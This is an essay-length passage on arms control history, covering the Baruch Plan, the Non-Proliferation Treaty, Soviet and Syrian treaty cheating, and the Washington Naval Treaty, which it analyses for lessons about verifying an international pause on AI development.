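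On 31 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that the talks stopped in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

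### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that the Baruch Plan would have preserved the American advantage. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote at the time that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process. Soviet officials also expected that the United States would in practice control any international authority, because it and its allies dominated the United Nations.

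These objections explain why Moscow rejected this plan, but they don't show that it would have accepted a fairer one. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He apparently did not fear an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." That recollection came late, and Zaidi and Dafoe had much less Soviet evidence than American, but it fits what Stalin did from August 1945 onwards. If Gromyko was right, the first two explanations reinforce each other, because each leader had good reason to think the other would keep the bomb.

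Secrecy made this worse. The United States was hiding how few bombs it had and trying to corner the world's high-grade uranium, so even talking was risky. For the Soviet Union, inspection meant showing foreigners where its atomic plants were. Its fear was reasonable, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop it from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

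Domestic politics is the weakest explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure. It put Baruch in charge, and he wrote his own plan partly out of ego. He then concentrated on the Security Council veto, although Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it hardly mattered, since countries could go to war with a violator whether or not the Council agreed. Scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of their time on the fight in Congress over civilian or military control of atomic energy at home. Without these problems, Washington might have offered the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage of that plan too, and Stalin would still have been building his own.

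Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power, or two countries already equal in nuclear and conventional strength. This gives forecasters reason to be wary of claims that a new proposal would succeed because it fixes one of the plan's flaws.

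The Americans also overrated their lead. One US war plan assumed that the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test and about when Bush and Conant had predicted. Officials who expected to stay ahead for a decade had little reason to offer better terms. If US officials now overestimate their lead over China, they could be just as unwilling to compromise.

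### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible

Governments next tried something much smaller. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the civilian uses of atomic energy, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency. It promotes nuclear power and inspects civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Unlike the authority Oppenheimer proposed, it does not own the world's uranium, and its founding did not require countries to give up their existing bombs. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay that looks for lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The agency's history supports that, although its inspectors had little to do until governments made a second agreement.

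Britain tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Neither superpower wanted more countries to follow. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the two used arms control more generally to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared that such challenges could bring them into conflict with each other. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits that description well. In 1946 a deal would have required each to trust the other with its survival, but by the mid-1960s both had large arsenals, and a treaty could let them keep those weapons.

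West Germany was the main obstacle. The United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, partly to give the West Germans a share in nuclear defence. The Soviet Union saw the fleet as a way for West Germany to get the bomb. Once the United States dropped the idea, the American and Soviet governments made quick progress. They presented identical drafts in August 1967 and opened the treaty for signature on 1 July 1968, and it took effect in March 1970.

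The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. France and China did not join until 1992. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

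In return, the countries without weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology, which many of them then expected to provide cheap power. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race, but they set no deadline, and the superpowers' combined stockpile kept growing until the 1980s. Perhaps the most valuable thing each non-nuclear country got was its neighbours' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons either. These countries also had some protection if the bargain went badly. The treaty initially had a 25-year term, which members extended indefinitely in 1995, and any member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

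Security guarantees also mattered, but the formal ones were weak. In June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declared that they would seek immediate Security Council action to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty that faced a nuclear attack, but any of the three could veto that action. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962 and then seen China test a nuclear bomb, was not reassured and stayed out of the treaty.

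Alliances did more to keep countries from building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could sign the treaty because American nuclear forces already protected them. That protection also gave the United States leverage. When South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s, American officials pressed both to stop, and neither could easily risk losing American protection. A country is much easier to persuade to give up a dangerous technology if a stronger ally will provide the security it would lose.

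### What the treaty has prevented

Critics count four more states that have acquired nuclear weapons since the 1968 treaty: Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel probably had its first crude weapons by 1967, so it does not really belong on the list. Of the four, only North Korea ever joined the treaty. The critics are right that the bomb spread where rivalries were most dangerous, but most of the governments there had refused the treaty's terms.

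Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty argue that nuclear weapons spread less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Defenders also point out that South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory after 1991. Maas's tally of abandoned nuclear programmes also supports their case.

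But Kennedy's number is a poor baseline, because he was warning about a possibility and many of the countries that could have built a bomb had no strong wish to. Several of the best-known reversals also came before the country joined the treaty. South Africa dismantled its weapons before signing. Argentina and Brazil wound down their nuclear rivalry and accepted mutual inspections in 1991, years before either became a member. In those cases the treaty gave governments a useful way to prove a decision they had already made, but it did not cause the decision.

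The pace of spread is a better test. After the first American explosion in 1945, four more countries tested bombs by 1964, or about one every five years. In the 62 years since then, five more, including South Africa, have built them, or about one every twelve years. The technology became easier to obtain over that period, so a faster pace would have been natural. But most of the countries with the strongest reasons to want a bomb had built one by 1964. The treaty, the inspections and the alliances together probably slowed the spread considerably, but nobody can cleanly separate the treaty's effect from that of the other two.

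### Why inspection can block an agreement

The Soviet fear of inspectors in 1946 is a common one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, when both would be better off keeping the same balance of power without the expense of arming. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a government that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would detect cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other.

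The trouble is that inspectors see more than they came for. A team that checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they work it out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period the first state can secretly invest in a weapon. It will keep to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

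The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W is the value of the state's position once it has the weapon, and V is the value of that position if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. τ is the chance that the watching state catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future.

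The more decisive the weapon, the closer the monitoring has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, k is 1, λ is 10 percent and there is no discounting. If the weapon would improve the state's position by 30, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 11 percent in each period. If the weapon would improve it by 60, the chance has to be at least 44 percent.

Inspection raises τ, but it also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. Past some level of openness, that state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if less openness than that is enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

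Rivals can therefore make a deal without inspections if they can see enough from outside, and a deal with inspections if these are fairly harmless. Otherwise they make none. Coe and Vaynman's main cases fit the pattern:

| Case | Could rivals check from outside? | How dangerous were inspections? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Not needed | Deal |
| Air and land forces between the world wars | No | Very | No deal |
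| Missile freeze talks, 1964 | No | Very | No deal |
| US-Soviet missile limits, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Deal |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Very | No deal |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Mildly, after a redesign | Deal |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | No | Very | No deal |

Aircraft are the closest of these to AI, because they were dual-use. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so a limit would have needed inspectors inside the factories and depots. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered its shortages. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

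Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles show that negotiators can sometimes find ways to check compliance while exposing fewer military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round it proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Some cheating would have been possible,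 but both governments judged the risk acceptable.

The evidence that officials worried about inspections is persuasive, but the evidence that this worry decided the outcome is less so. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure only shows how large the cases were. Two of the best comparisons also have other possible explanations. Satellites improved between 1964 and 1972, but the Soviet Union also caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze would no longer have locked it into second place. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles.

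Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control between the United States and its rivals is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman reply to this kind of argument that hostile aims do not matter if cheating is certain to be detected. Trachtenberg's view also does not easily explain the missile deals of 1972 and 1987, which the United States signed with the Soviet Union despite its hostile ideology.

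Coe and Vaynman expect deals to be easier where outside sensors are good, where both societies are open, or where both sides trust a third party to inspect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has such a third party in the International Atomic Energy Agency. Plants that make bomb material are also well suited to inspection because they are large, few and slow, and in most countries they hold few other military secrets.

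Between the world wars, governments could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, as an arms control measure. The ban would have been easy to verify but ruinous for the economy. A cap on compute involves a milder version of this trade-off. With a broader cap, inspectors need to know less about what each data centre is doing, but more civilian business has to stop.

### Leaders, followers and near-equals

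In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. If they had agreed to a ban and it had later collapsed, the Americans would have known how to build bombs again while the Soviets would still have been learning. The side that was behind therefore carried most of the risk, which it could escape by catching up. By 1972 both sides had large arsenals and would have restarted from roughly the same place. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the missile talks of that period as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. The talks do show that, but these rivals were nearly equal and could count each other's missiles from space.

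Unequal rivals might still agree if each expects to gain. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that policymakers have usually pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together, and that the Nixon administration combined all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But a leading power that seeks advantage will want terms that preserve its lead, which the weaker power has most reason to refuse. Baruch's plan had that problem, and so does offering China cooperation on safety while tightening chip controls.

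Many weaker countries accepted permanent inferiority under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most of them were not racing the superpowers, and the ones that mattered most had an ally's protection. China has no stronger ally to protect it if it gives up advanced AI. The treaty is a poor precedent for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because in 1968 the superpowers were limiting other countries rather than themselves. It is a reasonable precedent for how the two might bring other countries into a pause once they had agreed on one.

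The United States leads China in AI by an estimated six to twelve months. That gap is much smaller than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs, and China already has the technology. The situation therefore looks more like 1972 than 1946, which makes an agreement more likely than the Baruch Plan alone would suggest, provided that each side can find an acceptable way to check the other's compliance. If the United States first extends its lead to two years, as some policymakers want, it will make its offer from a position more like Baruch's.

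## Whether governments cheat in secret: biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Fear of inspectors has blocked many arms control agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem by signing a biological weapons ban that included no inspections. The Soviet Union then violated the ban for the rest of its existence.

### A ban without inspections

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and by the end of 1972 the country had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. As Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two superpowers then wrote the final text together and cut the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site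 verification. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring these weapons. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

The United States lost little by leaving out inspections, since Nixon's government saw little military use in germ weapons and was giving them up anyway. Inspections would also have been difficult to design. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that people working on early controls for biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce the weapons.

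In Coe and Vaynman's model of cheating, a treaty like this can hold only if neither side wants the weapon very much. Suppose again that the deal saves the two states 10, and that a secret programme costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. If nobody can catch an unfinished programme, a state will keep to the deal only if the weapon would improve its position by 20 or less. American officials saw almost no value in germ weapons, while Soviet officials evidently saw much more.

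### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders decided to violate the Biological Weapons Convention before they signed it. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. A top-secret order of the same year created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that answered to the military, and the Soviet pharmaceutical industry gave it a plausible cover.

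Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people. Leitenberg, who co-wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, counts 40 to 50 research and production facilities in the whole programme, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants could have started making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. Wasil and colleagues add that the military prepared some of these agents for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of that. He thinks the likely targets were in Europe and China, because the bombers that carried the weapons could not reach any of the American mainland except Alaska.

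### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The first report abroad came six months later, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt mentioned a germ accident. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and signals intercepts from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on tainted meat.

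The analysts were right but could not prove it. The Soviet government kept foreign investigators out of Sverdlovsk. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to review its evidence, and he found it weak. Other scientists pointed out that defensive research, which the convention allowed, could also have released the spores. Washington had meanwhile accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. That charge turned out to be unsubstantiated, which made the accusation about Sverdlovsk harder to believe. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

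He was able to visit in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. He published his final results in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which concluded that the spores had escaped from the military facility. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of it. People who had worked in the programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

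American officials therefore had grounds for suspicion within about six months of the outbreak, but did not have proof until thirteen years after it. A government deciding whether a rival has broken an AI pause would probably have to act on suspicion.

The proof of the wider programme came from people inside it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its research institutes, defected to Britain. In March 1990 American and British officials asked Moscow to shut the programme down, and they raised it as many as fifteen times between that May and July 1991, without success. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while denying it to Western leaders. A second defector, Ken Alibek, went to the United States in 1992.

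Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, and he repeated this publicly in May. That September Russia promised to let American and British experts into its military biological facilities, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

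### Why Moscow cheated

Many people in the Soviet programme did not believe that the United States had stopped its biological weapons work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a visit by four Soviet officials to former American germ laboratories in August 1972. Workers had barely begun converting the buildings to cancer research, and the Soviet health minister complained that the tour was superficial. Scientists in the Soviet programme had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that Washington was continuing the work and had moved it to universities and private companies.

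The United States had itself encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was still running. The CIA and the National Security Council found out in early 1971 and had the messages stopped by mid-year. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, his book with Zilinskas is less definite and allows that the messages may have reinforced an existing belief.

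Disbelief was probably only part of the explanation. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over but did not necessarily tell their subordinates. Two other men could use the supposed American programme to argue for their own work. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted money for genetic research, and he reportedly remarked that the Party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing germ programme, which some of his colleagues thought the country no longer needed as its nuclear forces grew.

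Soviet planners could also imagine uses for the weapons, such as killing the survivors of a nuclear war or offsetting China's much larger population. They expected to keep the programme secret, and mostly succeeded. Zilinskas had to infer many of these motives, because the documents remain classified and the scientists he interviewed had been too junior to take part in the decision.

Nixon's halt was real and public, and journalists watched the destruction of the weapons, but influential people in Moscow still argued that the Americans were cheating. If the United States paused AI development alone, Chinese officials and researchers who wanted funding could make the same argument about secret American laboratories, and it would be hard to refute.

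The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal system of inspections, even though the Soviet programme was exposed. Governments set up a group of experts in 1991 to study ways to verify compliance, and negotiators later drafted a protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials worried about companies' trade secrets and argued that a government could still cheat in facilities it did not have to declare.

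### Chemical weapons: declared stocks and hidden ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has much stronger rules. Members declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also make routine visits. If one member suspects another of breaking the treaty, it can request a challenge inspection, which can start at 12 hours' notice. The accused government has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection.

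This system worked well for the weapons that governments declared. Eight states declared stockpiles, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 7 July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that they had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so these two former enemies accounted for almost all of the total. The United States finished in 2023 after two five-year extensions.

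The destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons is some of the best evidence that rival powers will give up weapons under inspection, but those weapons had little military value. The total also covers only what governments declared, so it would miss any weapons they hid.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under Western pressure after alleged poison gas attacks. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more. From 2014 onwards, the organisation could not confirm that Syria's declaration was accurate or complete. Meanwhile, Syrian forces kept using gas. Russia protected Syria with its veto in the UN Security Council, and the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, a penalty they had never imposed on any member before.

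Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets and extensive records (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights to reward its cooperation (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)).

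Inspectors realised within about a year that something was wrong with Syria's declaration, much sooner than anyone uncovered the Soviet germ programme. Finding the hidden weapons took more than another eleven years and depended on a change of government. Inspections seem better at raising doubts than at settling them when the inspected government refuses to help.

Libya's hidden chemical weapons also became known only after a change of government. Libya joined the convention in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but Muammar Gaddafi's government did not declare some of its mustard gas and chemical munitions. The government that replaced his in 2011 declared them, and OPCW inspectors verified them in January 2012.

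### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

For the first two decades of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked material that governments had declared. Iraq took advantage of this after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. It began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, while inspectors kept visiting its declared sites and reported nothing wrong.

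After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council demanded that it disarm and gave inspectors far wider access. Within months they had found the enrichment work, and they then destroyed or removed the equipment. Meanwhile, the UN kept in place the sanctions it had imposed over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. In response to Iraq's nuclear cheating, the agency's members approved a stronger set of inspection rules in 1997, the Additional Protocol, which each country can choose whether to adopt. Governments made no comparable change after learning of the Soviet germ programme.

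North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon showed that it had extracted plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, on more occasions than it had admitted. It refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 the United States persuaded it to stay and to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. That deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

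The inspectors caught a discrepancy within months, years before North Korea tested a bomb, but other governments still did not prevent the test.

Iran began secret nuclear weapons work in the late 1990s, according to Wasil and colleagues, and an exiled opposition group exposed Iranian nuclear activities in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

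A government considering an AI pause might conclude from Iran's experience that it can comply and still lose what it was promised. Preparing secretly for breakout would then seem a sensible precaution.

### How closely governments watch each other

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence about ordinary agreements. Wan, Tefera and colleagues tried to describe the whole record in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states say about themselves. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they only consult each other about concerns. The lowest level, with no oversight, was the most common, accounting for nearly 40 percent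 of the agreements.

Verified agreements have also become rare. Governments concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which has since expired.

The study came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are loose. It lists the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as independently verified, although the American and Soviet governments inspected each other. It also measures oversight rather than cheating, and some agreements need little oversight because everyone can see what the parties are doing, as with the limits on large warships between the world wars. The decline since the 1990s is harder to attribute to these flaws, and it means that few working diplomats have negotiated a new inspection system.

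*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensively the parties could check one another. START I, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the politics of each negotiation explained better than the danger of the weapon did. The strictest systems were mostly between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, because each side had the motive and the ability to insist on them. Treaties among many states had weaker checks even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

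The researchers chose the weights behind these scores, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. If the pattern holds for AI, a deal between the United States and China could have fairly strict checks, while a treaty among many states would probably have weaker checks and more parties to monitor.

Strict checks have not guaranteed compliance. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles scored 53.74, but its on-site inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. Under New START, Russia refused to resume inspections and in February 2023 openly suspended its participation, although it said it would stay within the treaty's limits on weapons. An open refusal at least gives the other side warning. A state that faces regular inspections may find it easier to openly stop participating than to hide a large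 violation.

Wasil and colleagues found non-compliance in all five arrangements they examined: the nuclear inspection system, the START treaties, the chemical and biological conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls. One violator among nearly two hundred members was enough for an arrangement to count, so the finding does not show that parties usually cheat. In the nuclear, chemical and biological arrangements, their main examples of secret cheating were Iran, Syria and the Soviet Union. In the other two, the main offender was Russia, which stopped New START inspections openly and blocked updates to Wassenaar's control lists.

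### How often, for how long, and at what cost

The rate of cheating depends mostly on which governments go into the denominator. The Biological Weapons Convention had 187 members when Wasil and colleagues wrote, and only the Soviet Union is known to have violated it on a large scale, or about half of one percent of members. Two of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members, Syria and Libya, are proven to have hidden stocks, or about one percent. The number would rise to five if the suspicions about Myanmar, Iran and Russia mentioned in AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) are also correct. At least three of the roughly 185 Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons have secretly broken the treaty's rules.

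These rates are too low to use for an AI pause, because most members of these treaties never wanted the weapon. It makes more sense to count only governments that had something to give up. Eight states declared chemical stockpiles. Two of them, Syria and Libya, kept some back, and Russia did too if the accusations against it are true. The official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention are the United States, Britain and Russia, which took over from the Soviet Union. All three had run germ weapons programmes, and one of them cheated while it was still the Soviet Union.

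Among states that had the weapon, therefore, roughly one in four to one in three cheated over the life of an agreement. If two rivals each had a one-in-four chance of cheating, independently, the chance that at least one would cheat is 44 percent. At one in three each, it is 56 percent. The samples are tiny, and the two decisions would not be independent, because a government that thinks its rival is cheating has more reason to cheat itself. These agreements ran for decades, though, and a pause of a year or two would leave less time to start a secret programme.

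How long cheating stays hidden can only be measured for violations that someone eventually exposed. The table uses six.

| Violation | Time hidden | What exposed it | What other governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | 14 years from the treaty taking effect | A defector | Diplomatic protests |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war | Forced disarmament, continued sanctions |
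| North Korean plutonium | At most 7 years from joining, months from the first inspection | Inspectors' samples | A deal with aid, then sanctions after a bomb test |
| Iranian nuclear work | At least 3 years | An exiled opposition group | Sanctions, a deal, later bombing |
| Syrian chemical stocks | More than 12 years | A change of government | Loss of voting rights, later restored |
| Libyan chemical stocks | About 7 years | A change of government | No penalty, since the new government declared the stocks |

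The median is eight or nine years. It could be too low, because undiscovered violations are missing and some may have lasted longer. It could also be too high, because few people remember the small breaches that inspectors caught and corrected quickly, so those are missing too. Even if the true figure for AI were a quarter as long, a government could cheat throughout a two-year pause before anyone proved it. Routine inspection exposed only the North Korean violation.

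Discovery led to serious penalties in only three of the six cases, and the penalties seldom ended the violation. The IAEA and the OPCW cannot impose sanctions. They can refer a case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally. Iraq was disarmed because it had just lost a war over Kuwait, and the treaty had little to do with it. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite heavy penalties.

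The Soviet Union, the only great power among the six, faced no sanctions over its germ programme. China and the United States are also nuclear powers with Security Council vetoes, so either could expect similar treatment if it cheated on an AI pause. Each could, however, credibly threaten to resume its own work if the other cheated. After Pasechnik defected, the United States did not restart its germ weapons programme, because it still had no use for the weapons. It would have much stronger reasons to restart AI development, so proof of Chinese cheating would probably end the pause.

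## How long halts between rivals last: battleships and nuclear tests

Past halts between rivals have more often ended because a government wanted to resume and openly did so than because someone proved cheating, though such proof could also end an AI pause. Naval powers stopped building battleships in 1922 and started again in 1937. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and started again in 1961. They stopped again in the early 1990s and have not resumed. These cases are the closest in form to an AI pause, because the rivals gave up the same activity at the same time.

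### Why the battleship treaty took three months

The First World War left Britain, the United States and Japan with the strongest navies and no common enemy. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. On 12 November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes addressed a conference on naval arms in Washington. Delegates expected a welcome speech, but he called for an immediate stop to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and named the ones to abandon or scrap, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty 86 days later.

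The Washington Naval Treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3 among the three largest navies. With a few exceptions, governments could not start new capital ships until November 1931. Britain could build two, the United States could finish two that were nearly complete, and France and Italy could start some from 1927, though neither did during the ten-year halt. Later ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

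The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (UK Treaty Series, 1924) required the United States to scrap warships, including 13 that were still unfinished. Governments had to tell one another when they began a replacement ship and how large it was, but the treaty had no inspections. It would run until the end of 1936 and then stay in force until two years after any member gave notice that it was leaving.

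Money was a major reason for the speed. Britain was deep in debt, and its prime minister, David Lloyd George, wanted naval spending cut even if "the Sea Lords must be told to go to hell" (quoted in The National Interest). The US Senate was pressing President Harding to hold an arms conference. Scharre and Lamberth also list avoiding a costly race as a primary motive. A government that agreed to an AI pause would save much less, because private companies pay for most AI training.

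The governments also managed the talks well. Diplomats took charge and used the admirals only as technical advisers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but its delegates accepted 60 percent after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and knew roughly how far its delegates would compromise.

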